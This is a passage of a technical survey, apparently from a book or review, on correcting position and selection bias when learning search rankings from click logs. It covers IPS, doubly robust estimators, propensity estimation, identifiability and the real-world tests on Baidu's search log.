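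Unlike ordinary IPS, the policy-aware method therefore requires the engineer to know how the logging policy chose its pages. The policy also has to give every relevant document some chance of appearing, which requires deliberate randomness when pages are small. Oosterhuis and de Rijke tested a cautious version that randomized only the last place on the page, filling it with a document drawn at random from the remaining documents.

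With 100 million simulated clicks, their method learned almost equally well from short and long pages. Ordinary IPS, on a dataset with about 125 documents per query, needed pages of more than 50 results to find the best top five. Randomising the last place barely helped it, except on pages with a single result, because it did not adjust its weights for the randomisation. But their method gives large weights to clicks on rarely displayed documents. With 125 candidates and five places, each document outside the top four has one chance in 121 of getting the last place, where one simulated user in five looked, so each click on it has a weight of 605. Such large weights are less of a problem in a log of 100 million clicks than in a small one.

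Oosterhuis describes how to combine the affine and policy-aware corrections. The engineer subtracts $\beta_k$ for the position where the document appeared, then divides by the average of $\alpha_k$ over all positions where the policy might have put it, counting a page without the document as zero.

### Unclicked documents as negative examples

IPS gives an unbiased estimate of how good a ranking is, but an algorithm cannot minimise that estimate directly. A document's rank is a count of the documents with higher scores, and a slight change in the scores usually leaves every rank the same, so the estimate doesn't indicate which way to adjust the scores. Engineers therefore replace the count with a smooth penalty on each pair of documents, which grows as the clicked document's score falls relative to the other's. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2021) show in *Non-Clicks Mean Irrelevant?* that this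 replacement reintroduces some of the bias.

Swapping two relevant documents does not change the true objective, because the sum of their ranks stays the same. The smooth penalty, however, depends on their order. If the user saw and clicked only one of them, the penalty treats the other as a negative example and pushes it down, although the user had no chance to reject it. Larger weights on the clicks cannot prevent this. In simulations with 128,000 clicks, none of them mistaken, comparisons between pairs of relevant documents clearly worsened the resulting rankers.

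As a remedy, Wang and colleagues also weight the unclicked document in each pair by its own examination probability, so that the pair's weight is the ratio of the two propensities. An unclicked result then counts more as a negative example if most people saw it, and less if it was far down the page. This weight approximates the ideal one, which is the probability that a user examined the document given that she did not click on it. For document B in the earlier example, 680 of 1,000 impressions end without a click, and the user looked at the document in only 80 of those. The ideal weight is therefore about 0.12, while the approximation uses 0.4.

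### Adding a prediction

IPS ignores similarity between documents, so a document with no clicks has an estimated relevance of zero, even if people like almost everything similar to it. An alternative, the direct method, trains a regression model to predict relevance from a document's features and uses the predictions in place of clicks. The predictions vary much less than IPS estimates do, but any errors in the model carry over to them.

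A doubly robust estimator combines the two. It starts with the prediction $\hat{\gamma}$ and uses weighted data only to correct the prediction's errors. In its general form, the estimate from one impression is

$$\hat{\gamma} + \frac{e}{\hat{\theta}}\,\big(r - \hat{\gamma}\big), \qquad\text{with bias}\qquad \Big(\frac{\theta}{\hat{\theta}} - 1\Big)\big(\gamma - \hat{\gamma}\big)$$

where $\hat{\theta}$ is the propensity that the engineer uses and $\theta$ is the true one. The bias is a product of two errors, so it disappears if either the propensity or the prediction is correct. If both are slightly off, the product is smaller than either.

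Statisticians had used such estimators for years in other fields, but the formula requires knowing whether the person examined the item ($e$), and a click log shows this only for clicked items. Oosterhuis therefore replaces $e$ with its average for the position. Since $e \cdot r$ is the click $c$, the correction becomes $(c - \theta_k\hat{\gamma})/\hat{\theta}$, the gap between the actual click and the click rate that the prediction implies, divided by $\hat{\theta}$.

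Suppose that only 5 per cent of people examine document B and that a regression model predicts a relevance of 0.7, when the truth is 0.8. After 1,000 impressions the methods compare as follows, treating the prediction as fixed:

| Method | Average estimate of B's relevance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| IPS with clipping at 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Prediction alone | 0.70 | 0 |
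| Doubly robust with clipping at 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.06 |

The doubly robust estimate is as steady as clipped IPS but doesn't have its large bias. In simulations with five results per page, Oosterhuis found that it needed fewer than a million logged interactions to match IPS with a billion. Even the predictions alone could beat IPS when the log was not very large.

However, the doubly robust estimator protects against fewer errors than its name suggests. In the earlier example, 40 per cent of people examine B, but the engineer believes that 70 per cent do. Even with a perfect prediction of 0.8, her estimate is $0.8 + (0.32 - 0.7 \times 0.8)/0.7 = 0.46$, the same as with plain IPS. A good prediction compensates for clipping or for a mistake about how often the logging policy displayed the document, but not for a mistake about how often people examine it, because the correction uses that figure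 to calculate the expected clicks. The regression model also usually learns from the same clicks and propensities, so an error in them can affect both parts of the estimate.

### How far the approach can go

All of these methods depend on a model of how people click. An engineer could avoid using one by treating each whole page as a single choice and weighting it by the probability that the logging policy would show it. But 24 documents can fill five places in more than five million ways, and every page that the new system might show needs some chance of appearing in the log, so the weights would be enormous. Whole answers from a language model pose a similar problem. Because a click model lets the engineer correct one document at a time, researchers have kept adding new models of behaviour and deriving a correction for each.

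Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, asks which kinds of behaviour this strategy could ever handle. Nearly all the existing estimators have the same form. Each impression gets one number if the user clicked and another if she did not, and the estimate is the average. Call the numbers $f_1$ and $f_0$. They may depend on how the engine displayed the document, but not on its relevance, which is unknown. If the document gets clicks with probability $P$, the average tends towards

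$$P f_1 + (1-P) f_0 \;=\; f_0 + (f_1 - f_0)\,P$$

This is a straight line in $P$, so it can equal the relevance of every document that might appear in that position only if $P$ is a straight line in relevance, $P = \alpha\gamma + \beta$. Randomised display loosens the condition a little, because only the average over the displays has to equal the relevance. The affine correction is therefore already the most general one of its kind. An estimator of this form converges on the true value with unlimited data if and only if it is unbiased, so a larger log does not help when the condition fails.

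The cascade model passes the test because the probability that a user reaches a document depends only on the documents above it, so for a given page it acts as a fixed slope. A model in which a shopper looks at every item and then picks one fails. Suppose she picks each item with probability equal to its relevance divided by the total relevance on the page, and the relevance of the other items adds up to 0.5. An item with relevance 0.25 then gets a third of the clicks, one with 0.5 gets half, and one with 1.0 gets two thirds. The curve flattens because raising an item's relevance also raises the total it is divided by, and no choice of $f_1$ and $f_0$ can make it a straight line. This model of choice is standard in economics and is a plausible description of someone comparing products.

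The result does not rule out other approaches, such as fitting a model of any form to the clicks and estimating relevance from its parameters. Neural versions of this approach have done well in practice, but Oosterhuis finds no general guarantee that the best-fitting parameters are the true ones, even when the model describes users correctly.

A proof of unbiasedness can also rest on an assumption that holds only if clicks are already unbiased. Unbiased LambdaMART assumes that at each rank the probability of a click is a constant $a$ times the document's relevance, and the probability of no click is a constant $b$ times its irrelevance. Take two documents shown at the same rank, with relevances of 0.2 and 0.6. The two probabilities must add up to one for each document, so $0.2a + 0.8b = 1$ and $0.6a + 0.4b = 1$. The only solution is $a = b = 1$, which means that the clicks had no bias. The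 method has still reportedly improved real search results, so its usefulness must come from something other than the proof. Oosterhuis recommends that researchers stop calling the field "unbiased" learning to rank and use "debiased" or "click-based" instead.

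## How is the chance of being noticed estimated?

The weights in inverse propensity scoring depend on $\theta_k$, the probability that a user examines rank $k$, which click logs don't record. The click rate at each rank is a poor substitute, because results near the top are usually better as well as more visible. To separate the effects of visibility and relevance, an engineer can change what users see, look for changes the engine has already made, or fit a model of attention and relevance to the clicks.

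Only the ratios between the $\theta_k$ at different ranks matter for choosing a ranking. Multiplying every $\theta_k$ by the same constant rescales every IPS estimate equally, so the same ranking still scores best. Most methods therefore set $\theta_1$ to 1 and estimate $\theta_k/\theta_1$.

### Changing what users see

The most direct method is to shuffle the results at random for some users. Every rank then has the same average relevance $\bar\gamma$, so the click rate at rank $k$ is $\theta_k\bar\gamma$. Dividing this by the click rate at rank 1 gives $\theta_k/\theta_1$. The method assumes only the position-based model, in which examination depends on rank alone.

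The drawback is that people in the experiment get bad results. The estimate also goes out of date when the page design or people's habits change. Ai, Bi and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation*, simulated this by measuring position bias on two million shuffled searches and then training rankers on clicks with a different degree of bias. When the bias had since become milder, correcting with the old estimates produced a worse ranker than not correcting at all. When it had become more severe, the old estimates still helped, but less than before.

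Joachims and colleagues use a less disruptive experiment. They swap the top result with the one at a random rank $k$ and compare how often users click on the same document at each of the two ranks. If 30 per cent of users click on it when it stays on top and 12 per cent when it moves to fourth place, then $\theta_4/\theta_1$ is $0.12/0.30 = 0.4$. They did this for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles, using ranks down to 21. The ratios were noisy, so they blended them with the ordinary click rates at each rank, and the smallest estimated examination probability was about 0.12. The blending probably made the lower ranks look less visible than they were, since ordinary click rates also fall because lower-ranked results are worse.

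Swapping the first and twentieth results still puts a weak result on top. Engineers can swap only neighbouring results instead and multiply the ratios:

$$\frac{\theta_4}{\theta_1} = \frac{\theta_2}{\theta_1}\cdot\frac{\theta_3}{\theta_2}\cdot\frac{\theta_4}{\theta_3}$$

Users hardly notice these swaps, but each ratio in the chain adds its own error.

### Using changes that have already happened

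Search companies often test a new ranker on part of their traffic while the old one serves the rest. The two rankers put many documents at different ranks, so the logs already contain something like a swap experiment. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues call their use of these logs "intervention harvesting" in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018).

To compare ranks $k$ and $k'$, they take the documents that one ranker puts at $k$ and another puts at $k'$ for the same query. The estimator is

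$$\frac{\hat\theta_k}{\hat\theta_{k'}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{clicks at } k} 1/w_k}{\sum_{\text{clicks at } k'} 1/w_{k'}}$$

where both sums include only those documents. The weight $w_k$ is the total number of searches handled by the rankers that put the document at rank $k$ for that query. It corrects for the fact that some rankers serve more traffic than others.

Suppose the old ranker handled 6,000 searches and the new one 3,000. Documents that the old ranker puts second and the new one puts fifth got 900 clicks in second place and 180 in fifth. Because the old ranker handled twice as many searches, we divide each count by the number of searches, which gives $900/6{,}000 = 0.15$ for second place and $180/3{,}000 = 0.06$ for fifth. The ratio of these rates is 0.4, so we estimate that people examine fifth place 0.4 times as often as second. Using the raw counts would have given 0.2.

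The same query does not have to occur twice, because the engineer can run the other ranker on a logged query to see where it would have put the document. However, all the rankers must receive the same mix of queries and users, which a test that assigns traffic at random ensures. If a shop instead replaced its ranker just before Christmas, a change in what people wanted could be mistaken for a change in what they noticed.

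Rankers seldom move a document from first place to tenth, so direct comparisons between distant ranks are scarce. Agarwal and colleagues therefore fit all pairs of ranks at once. They choose one examination probability for each rank and one average relevance for each pair of ranks to match the observed clicks and non-clicks, then discard the relevances. In simulations, this method reached the same accuracy as chaining together comparisons of neighbouring ranks with at most a tenth of the data.

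They also compared harvesting with real swap experiments. On a search engine for the arXiv archive of scientific papers, they split about 53,000 queries between the two methods. The resulting curves mostly agreed, and harvesting gave narrower margins of error without showing users any swaps. In Google Drive, the two rankers returned identical top-five lists for three quarters of the queries, but 877,689 queries still provided enough differences to produce a curve close to the one from swaps. The Drive comparison is less exact because the swap data came from a different period and a different ranker.

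Swapping and harvesting both assume that moving a document changes only whether people look at it. Trust bias breaks this assumption. In the earlier example of trust bias, an irrelevant document loses a larger share of its clicks than a relevant one when it moves from first to fifth place, so the result of the experiment depends on how relevant the moved documents are.

### Estimating attention and relevance together

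Other methods estimate attention and relevance from the same clicks, without changing the rankings. Xuanhui Wang and other researchers proposed one such method, regression-EM, in 2018. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting models with hidden quantities. Here, the hidden quantities are whether the user examined a result and whether it was relevant to her.

The algorithm starts with guesses for each examination probability $\theta$ and each document's relevance $\gamma$. A click means that the user examined the document and found it relevant. For a result without a click, the expectation step calculates how likely each was:

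$$P(\text{examined}\mid\text{no click}) = \frac{\theta(1-\gamma)}{1-\theta\gamma}, \qquad P(\text{relevant}\mid\text{no click}) = \frac{\gamma(1-\theta)}{1-\theta\gamma}$$

If the examination probability $\theta$ is 0.4 and the relevance probability $\gamma$ is 0.5, an unclicked result has a 25 per cent chance of having been examined and a 37.5 per cent chance of being relevant. The maximisation step then sets the new $\theta_k$ to the average examination probability over all results at rank $k$, and fits a regression model to predict the relevance probabilities from document features. The algorithm repeats both steps until the values settle.

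The regression model works from features, so queries don't have to repeat. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that building an accurate relevance model is as hard as learning to rank, and errors in that model distort the estimates of attention. On the Google Drive data, regression-EM's estimates were far from the curve measured by the swap experiment, though closer than raw click rates.

Ai and colleagues start from a symmetry in the problem. If the engineer knew how visible each rank was, she could learn relevance by weighting clicks. If she knew how relevant each document was, she could learn visibility in the same way. Their dual learning algorithm trains a ranker, which gives document $y$ a score $f(y)$, alongside a position model, which gives rank $k$ a score $g_k$. Each model has its own loss:

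$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{ranker}} &= -\sum_{\text{clicked } y} \frac{\hat\theta_1}{\hat\theta_{k(y)}}\,\log\frac{e^{f(y)}}{\sum_z e^{f(z)}}\\
L_{\text{position}} &= -\sum_{\text{clicked } y} \frac{\hat\gamma_{\text{top}}}{\hat\gamma_y}\,\log\frac{e^{g_{k(y)}}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $k(y)$ is the rank where the user clicked on $y$. The position model produces the estimates $\hat\theta$, and the ranker produces the estimates $\hat\gamma$, where $\hat\gamma_{\text{top}}$ is the estimate for the document ranked first. The ranker's loss gives extra weight to clicks at ranks that people seldom examine, as in ordinary IPS. The position model's loss gives extra weight to clicks on documents that seem irrelevant, since a rank where even poor documents get clicks must be highly visible. For each batch of searches, the algorithm calculates both losses with the current estimates, then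 adjusts both models.

In simulations, this method performed as well as a ranker that used estimates from shuffled results, and it adapted when the position bias changed. But errors in either model can cause errors in the other. The derivation by Ai and colleagues implies that if the ranker underestimates the relevance of tenth-place documents by half, relative to those at the top, the position model will estimate that people examine tenth place twice as often as they do. Their proof that both models reach the best solution requires each loss to have a simple bowl shape, which the loss of a deep neural ranker like theirs generally lacks. They acknowledge that the method may not work well if even the best available ranker is poor. *Unbiased LambdaMART* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extends joint estimation to pairs of documents.

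Many companies use a simpler design called a two-tower model, in which one part of the model scores relevance and the other scores position. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, analyse the common additive version:

$$P(\text{click on } d \text{ at rank } k) = \sigma\big(b_k + s(x_d)\big)$$

Here $b_k$ is the position score, $s(x_d)$ is the relevance score calculated from the document's features $x_d$, and $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model. Engineers train both parts together to predict clicks, then rank documents by $s$ alone. The position part can also take other inputs, such as the type of device or how much of the screen a result fills. But this model adds scores, while the position-based model multiplies probabilities, so the two describe users differently. If only 30 per cent of people examine a rank, the position-based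 model never predicts a click rate above 30 per cent there, but the additive model can predict one close to 100 per cent if the relevance score is high enough.

### When many answers fit the clicks

Suppose a document always appears in third place and gets clicks in 20 per cent of searches. Perhaps 40 per cent of searchers look at it and half of those find it relevant ($0.4 \times 0.5$), or perhaps 80 per cent look and a quarter of those find it relevant ($0.8 \times 0.25$). Collecting more clicks in the same position would confirm the 20 per cent figure but not show which explanation is right. This affects the ranking because another document that 40 per cent of searchers find relevant should rank below this one in the first case and above it in the second.

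Showing the same document at different ranks separates its relevance from the chance that it is noticed. Suppose a document gets clicks in 20 per cent of searches when it is in third place, and everyone examines first place. If it gets clicks in 50 per cent of searches when moved to first place, its relevance is 0.5 and third place has an examination probability of 0.4. If it gets clicks in only 25 per cent, its relevance is 0.25 and the examination probability is 0.8.

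Only some documents need to appear at more than one rank. *Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats two ranks as linked if some document appeared at both. It proves that the clicks determine relevance, up to a common factor, if and only if these links connect all the ranks, directly or through other ranks. Suppose some documents appeared only at ranks 1 and 2, and the others only at ranks 3 and 4. Halving the examination probabilities at ranks 3 and 4 and doubling the relevance of every document shown there would not change any click rate, as long as no relevance exceeded 1. A single document shown at both ranks 2 and 3 would rule this out.

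To see what happens when the condition fails, Chen and colleagues simulated clicks on rankings with two disconnected groups of ranks. Three joint methods predicted the click rates almost perfectly, but their relevance estimates were often wrong. Adding one swap between the groups fixed this almost completely:

| Method | Correlation with true relevance, ranks disconnected | After connecting them with one swap |
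|---|---|---|
| Regression-EM | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Dual learning algorithm | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Two-tower model (multiplying probabilities) | 0.83 | 1.00 |

So an engineer can't judge these methods by how well they predict clicks. Chen and colleagues suggest finding the disconnected groups first and making only the swaps needed to join them, preferably with documents and ranks that get many clicks. If she can't run swaps, she can assume that two similar ranks are equally visible. In the same simulation, treating neighbouring ranks 3 and 4 this way gave a correlation of 0.975, but the assumption distorts the estimates more when the ranks differ more.

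The condition is harder to meet when a model assumes that attention depends on more than rank, because each combination of rank and, for example, result type then needs its own examination probability and its own links. Chen and colleagues counted 20,704 such combinations in TianGong-ST, a large log of real searches, and found that they fell into 2,900 disconnected groups. A more realistic model of attention can therefore make relevance impossible to recover from the same log. Chatbot feedback has the same problem, because whether a user copies or likes an answer depends on both her tendency to respond and her opinion of the answer.

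A live engine often shows the same ranking every time someone enters a query, so exact document swaps may never occur. Hager and colleagues prove that similar documents at different ranks can serve the same purpose as swaps. If a model's relevance score changes smoothly with the features, two documents with nearly the same features must get nearly the same score, so any difference in their click rates has to come from position. Such pairs connect the ranks at which they appear. However, adding features makes close matches rarer, and deep networks can give very different scores to similar documents.

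Their simulations varied how often the search engine replaced its usual ranking with a random one. When the engine always showed the same ranking for each query, models that used document features recovered the position effects accurately, but a model with a separate relevance value for every document did not. All of the models succeeded when some of the rankings were random. However, the feature-based models had the same form as the rule that generated the simulated clicks, and a model may not match real clicks that closely.

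### When good documents are already on top

Researchers had noticed that two-tower models learned worse rankings as the engine that collected the clicks got better. A common explanation was confounding. A good engine puts relevant documents on top, so position and relevance are correlated, and the model can't separate their effects on clicks.

Hager and colleagues show that this correlation is harmless if the model can describe the clicks exactly and the ranks are connected. Let $\pi_0(d,k)$ be the probability that the logging policy shows document $d$ at rank $k$, and let $\varepsilon(d,k)$ be the true click probability minus the model's prediction. For a single query, training settles where

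$$\sum_k \pi_0(d,k)\,\varepsilon(d,k) = 0 \ \text{ for every } d, \qquad \sum_d \pi_0(d,k)\,\varepsilon(d,k) = 0 \ \text{ for every } k$$

The logging policy makes no difference if the model can match every click probability, because all the errors are then zero. Otherwise, the errors have to cancel out on average, and the policy determines each error's weight in that average.

For example, suppose an engine's ranking uses whether a page is up to date, but the new model lacks this feature. For some query, the up-to-date page is relevant to 60 per cent of searchers and the outdated one to 30 per cent, and their other features are identical. The engine always puts the up-to-date page first, where everyone looks, and the outdated page second, where half of people look, so they get clicks in 60 and 15 per cent of searches. The new model cannot distinguish the pages, so it attributes the whole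 difference to position and estimates that 25 per cent of people examine second place instead of the true 50. If the engineer uses that estimate for IPS, the outdated page gets an estimated relevance of $0.15/0.25 = 0.6$, the same as the better page.

The simulations by Hager and colleagues included a similar case, in which the logging policy used 136 features and the new model only 100. They also tried fitting a linear model to non-linear relevance, and having the engine sort documents by expert grades that the features could not fully predict. In all three cases the estimates of position bias were wrong, and the errors grew as the engine's rankings became less random. The errors were just as large when the engine put the best documents at the bottom, so they came from uneven placement, not the quality of the ranking. Earlier simulations had also sorted documents by expert grades. When Hager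 and colleagues replaced the grades with a ranker trained on the features, good logging policies did much less damage, so part of the original concern came from how researchers had set up their simulations.

They first recommend fixing the model, for instance by including the features that the old engine used. If that is impossible, they weight each observation, clicked or not, by $1/\pi_0(d,k)$. These weights compensate for documents that the engine seldom puts at a given rank, whereas ordinary IPS weights compensate for ranks that people seldom examine. Suppose the engine in the example puts the up-to-date page first only 90 per cent of the time, and second otherwise. Without weights, the model estimates that 29 per cent of people examine second place. With them, both pages count equally at both ranks and the estimate is the correct 50 per cent, although the model still cannot distinguish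 the up-to-date page from the other.

In the simulations, the weights removed the extra error caused by the logging policy but not the error caused by the wrong model. The weights did not help when the engine always showed the same ranking, because there were no observations of documents at other ranks to weight. Hager and colleagues calculated the weights by counting how often each document appeared at each rank for each query, which is difficult when queries rarely repeat. They present the method mainly as evidence that they have found the right mechanism. Their simulated users all followed the additive click model, unlike the users in real logs such as those from the search company Baidu.

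Hager and colleagues also say that parts of their advice conflict. Adding features helps the model predict clicks but makes it harder to find similar documents at different ranks, while a simpler model has the opposite effect. Showing some users randomised results reduces both problems but gives those users worse rankings.

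## Do click corrections work on real search traffic?

Most of the evidence for click corrections comes from simulated users, because few researchers outside search companies can obtain real logs or change a live ranking. The corrections usually help in these simulations, but results with real users are mixed, and tests on the largest public log found almost no benefit.

### Real documents, invented clicks

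A semi-synthetic test combines real documents with simulated clicks. Joachims and colleagues used a Yahoo dataset in which experts had graded documents from 0 to 4, and counted grades 3 and 4 as relevant. They trained a weak ranker on 1 per cent of the graded data to stand in for the old search engine. In each simulated search, this ranker ordered the documents, and a program simulated which ones the user examined and clicked. The user examined the document at rank $k$ with probability $(1/k)^\eta$. The researchers then trained new rankers on the clicks alone and scored them against the expert grades for other queries.

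The design lets researchers vary one condition at a time while knowing the right answer. There is no position bias at $\eta = 0$, and the bias increases with $\eta$. The IPS ranker beat the naive one whenever the bias was substantial, and its lead grew as the share of simulated clicks on irrelevant documents rose, up to 60 per cent.

Such a test shows that a correction works if people behave as the formula assumes, but it gives no evidence that they do. It also assumes that users and experts agree perfectly, because it uses the same expert grades to generate the clicks and to judge which ranker is better.

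Researchers still rely on simulated clicks. *Towards Two-Stage Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Gupta, Liao and de Rijke, 2025) used film ratings to simulate a large ranking system in which a fast model picks 500 candidates and a second model ranks them. After a million simulated interactions, training the two models jointly on reweighted clicks gave a normalised DCG of 0.504, compared with 0.489 for training them independently. The simulated users again followed the position-based model.

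### Live tests

Joachims and colleagues also tried IPS on the search engine for scientific articles where they had run their swap experiment. They collected about 7,200 clicks over 21 days and trained one ranker with IPS weights and another without. They compared the rankers by interleaving, which merges two rankers' results into a single list and counts the clicks on each ranker's results. Each ranker gets about the same share of the top places, so position bias favours neither.

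| IPS ranker against | Queries won | Queries lost | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine's existing ranker | 87 | 48 | 83 |
| The naive ranker | 95 | 60 | 102 |

If the rankers were equally good, differences this large would arise by chance in about one in a thousand tests against the existing ranker and six in a thousand against the naive one. The existing ranker used hand-set weights, so it may have been easy to beat. The win over the naive ranker is better evidence for the correction, because the naive and corrected rankers learned from the same clicks. Still, the test covered a few hundred queries on one specialised search engine.

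Xuanhui Wang and other researchers at Google had already used propensities in personal search, where people search their own messages and files. *Learning to Rank with Selection Bias in Personal Search* (2016) reports significant improvements in online experiments on one of the world's largest personal search engines. The researchers trained only on queries with clicks, so they weighted each one by the inverse of its chance of getting a click. IPS corrects for a different problem. They estimated the weights by showing some users results in random order. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments because the messages and files are private.

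### Baidu's search log

In 2022 the Chinese search company Baidu and academic researchers released Baidu-ULTR, a log of more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April of that year. Its test set has 7,008 queries, for which experts graded about 400,000 query-document pairs from 0 to 4. The team tried four standard corrections, and none did better overall than a ranker trained on uncorrected clicks.

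Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, found reasons to doubt this result. A random ordering of the graded documents scored higher than every method in the original comparison. The original IPS weights came from a software library and were not based on data from Baidu's users. More than 20 per cent of the documents were placeholders, such as entries with only a dash for a title. Competitors in later contests had reported much better rankings, but they had changed many things at once and seldom checked how much the click correction helped.

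So they cleaned the data and ran the comparison again. They first estimated position bias using three versions of intervention harvesting and regression-EM. All four methods produced roughly the same steep curve, with attention concentrated at the top of the page.

Next they trained small ranking models on about 1.8 million sessions, using document features that a language model had computed in advance. They also trained six language models from scratch to do the ranking. These were cross-encoders, which read the query and the document together and return a score. In both cases some models used a pointwise loss, which treats each document separately, and others a listwise loss, which compares the documents on a page with one another. The table gives the DCG of the top ten results, judged by the expert grades:

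| Loss and correction | Small ranker on fixed features | Cross-encoder from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, naive | 7.546 | 7.251 |
| Pointwise, two-tower | 7.639 | 7.456 |
| Pointwise, IPS | 7.436 | 6.296 |
| Listwise, naive | 7.844 | 8.478 |
| Listwise, IPS | 7.885 | 7.450 |
| Listwise, dual learning algorithm | 7.890 | 7.802 |

For comparison, random order scored 6.693. In the small rankers, the choice of loss mattered far more than the correction. Another naive loss, LambdaRank, reached 8.233 on the same features, while no correction added more than about 0.1 to its naive counterpart. In the cross-encoders, the corrections had large effects, mostly bad, and the best of the six models had no correction. Training one cross-encoder took about 46 hours on four processors, so Hager and colleagues used default settings for them. Tuning might change some of these gaps.

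Every pointwise correction reduced the small rankers' error in predicting clicks, on all three feature sets tested. The pointwise IPS cross-encoder also predicted clicks better than the naive one, but its rankings were worse than random order.

BM25 did better than every model that learned from clicks. It is a formula from the 1990s that scores a document by how often it contains the words of the query, giving rare words more weight. It reached 9.544 without any tuning. Some of the small rankers received BM25 scores among their inputs, but the best of them reached 7.810 after training on clicks, so they would have ranked better by using the BM25 score alone.

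### Why did the corrections fail?

Baidu's users probably did have a position bias, since the four estimates agree, but the estimates could still be too high or too low. Hager and colleagues suspect that documents changed rank in the log mainly because Baidu used information about the context of a search that is missing from the dataset. If Baidu moved a document up when it suited the user better, harvesting would attribute the extra clicks to visibility and overstate the bias. The IPS weights for low positions would then be too large. In simulations, overstating the bias does more harm than understating it.

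#### A strong logging policy

Another possible explanation is the quality of Baidu's own ranking, since a good logging policy can lead a model to confuse relevance with position. *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models* (de Haan and Hager, 2024) tested this by training a model to reproduce the order in which Baidu had shown its results. On the expert-graded queries, the imitating model scored a normalised DCG of 0.353, against 0.317 for random order. The difference is significant, so a model trained on this data could confuse relevance with position, but the imitating model was far from an excellent ranker by the experts' grades.

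They then tried two remedies other researchers had designed for this problem. One randomly switches off the position part of a two-tower model during training, and the other adjusts the position estimates using the imitated ranking. An ordinary two-tower model scored 0.375 and a naive one 0.366. The remedies scored 0.369 and 0.366, so they removed most or all of the two-tower model's small gain. The two-tower model also did no worse on queries that the imitation already ranked well, where the confusion should have been greatest. The evidence is indirect, because Baidu's real rankings for the graded queries are not public.

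#### Richer user behaviour

The position-based model may be too simple for Baidu's users. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, found that among sessions with clicks, about two thirds had one click, a third had two, and 1.2 per cent had more. People who find what they need stop clicking. Other good results on the page then get no clicks, although users may have seen them, and a learner treats those results as irrelevant.

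The position of the click may indicate how often this happens. The researchers trained a separate ranker for each click position, using only sessions with a single click. Clicks on the first and fourth results produced better rankers than clicks on the second and third. They suggest that a phone screen usually fits three results, so someone who scrolls to the fourth has probably rejected the first three, while someone who clicks on the second may have found the first acceptable too.

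Their correction adds a factor to the position-based model:

$$P(\text{click on } d) = P(d \text{ examined}) \cdot P(d \text{ relevant}) \cdot P(\text{the search gets a click})$$

They assume that a page full of good results is more likely to get a click, but also leaves more good results unclicked. Dividing by the last factor gives such pages less weight in training. They compared this method with others on 485,342 sessions from Baidu's log, again using expert grades for the final test:

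| Method | Normalised DCG of the top ten |
|---|---|
| Weighting unclicked results by their visibility | 0.409 |
| BM25 | 0.477 |
| IPS | 0.493 |
| Naive | 0.495 |
| Dual learning algorithm | 0.495 |
| Three remedies for a strong logging policy | 0.496 to 0.498 |
| Estimating attention from other clicks on the page | 0.500 |
| Position and page-level weights combined | 0.502 |

The standard corrections again failed to beat the naive ranker, confirming the main result with different inputs and different researchers, some of them from Baidu. Methods that allow for more complicated behaviour did beat the naive ranker by statistically significant margins, but the best one improved on its score by only 1.5 per cent, mostly on rare queries. Most of the click-trained rankers also beat BM25 this time, probably because their inputs included the score of a strong language model.

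The method that performed worst in the table weights unclicked results. Yu and colleagues took it from *Non-Clicks Mean Irrelevant?*, where it had worked well in simulations. On Baidu, the most visible unclicked results are often relevant, but users did not need them because they were already satisfied. The method therefore moved good documents down the ranking.

The remedies for a strong logging policy helped slightly in this comparison, whereas de Haan and Hager found no benefit from similar ones. Hager and colleagues later analyzed two-tower models and found that the logging policy distorts the estimates only when the model cannot describe the clicks. This may explain the difference, as how much a remedy helps could depend on the model and features it is used with. *RewardRank* (2025) also departs from judging documents separately by training on whether a page received any click. It reports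 better rankings on Baidu's log than the naive and IPS results of 2024.

Complicated user behaviour probably explains part of the failure, but Hager and colleagues object that in earlier simulations, corrections based on the position-based model still helped when users followed a more complex model, though less than the right correction would have. For these corrections not to help at all, the other biases would have to overwhelm position bias, which the estimates show is large.

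#### Different documents in the test

After cleaning, Baidu's training log had about eight results per page, all of which the engine had ranked highly. The experts graded about 55 documents per query from the top thousand candidates, and many of the graded documents were presumably poor. Only 12.7 per cent of the graded queries appeared in the training log, where they made up less than 0.1 per cent of all queries.

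This mismatch could explain why BM25 did so well. Counting matching words is a good way to discard pages on the wrong subject, but the engine has already discarded those pages before users see the results. Among the pages that remain, one with few matching words may be there because it has some other merit, so a learner trained on clicks could even conclude that matching words count against a page.

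*Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this explanation. Adding documents that were certainly irrelevant to the training data of click-based rankers made the rankers better at separating relevant documents from irrelevant ones and at ordering the relevant documents among themselves. The lack of such documents would explain why scores were low overall, but it doesn't as easily explain the small difference between corrected and naive rankers, which learned from the same pages.

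#### Users and experts who disagree

De Haan and Hager also trained a ranker on expert grades and tested it on unseen queries. It reached a DCG of 10.95, compared with 7.62 for their two-tower model, despite having far less data. They suggest that users and experts may value different documents. An expert judges a page in isolation, while a user may be in the middle of a longer search and want something she can act on. However, the expert-trained ranker also had the advantage of training on the same mix of good and bad documents as in the test, so disagreement between users and experts cannot explain the whole 3.3-point gap.

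Yu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available large language model (LLM), label about 2.6 million query-document pairs, and compared rankers trained on those labels with rankers trained on clicks. The click-trained rankers did better on common queries but worse on the rest. They made more use of signs of a page's quality and authority, while the LLM-trained rankers were better at matching a page's meaning to the query. So clicks contain information about quality that a reader of the text can miss, at least for queries with enough clicks. Combining the two kinds of label improved rankings for both common and rare queries.

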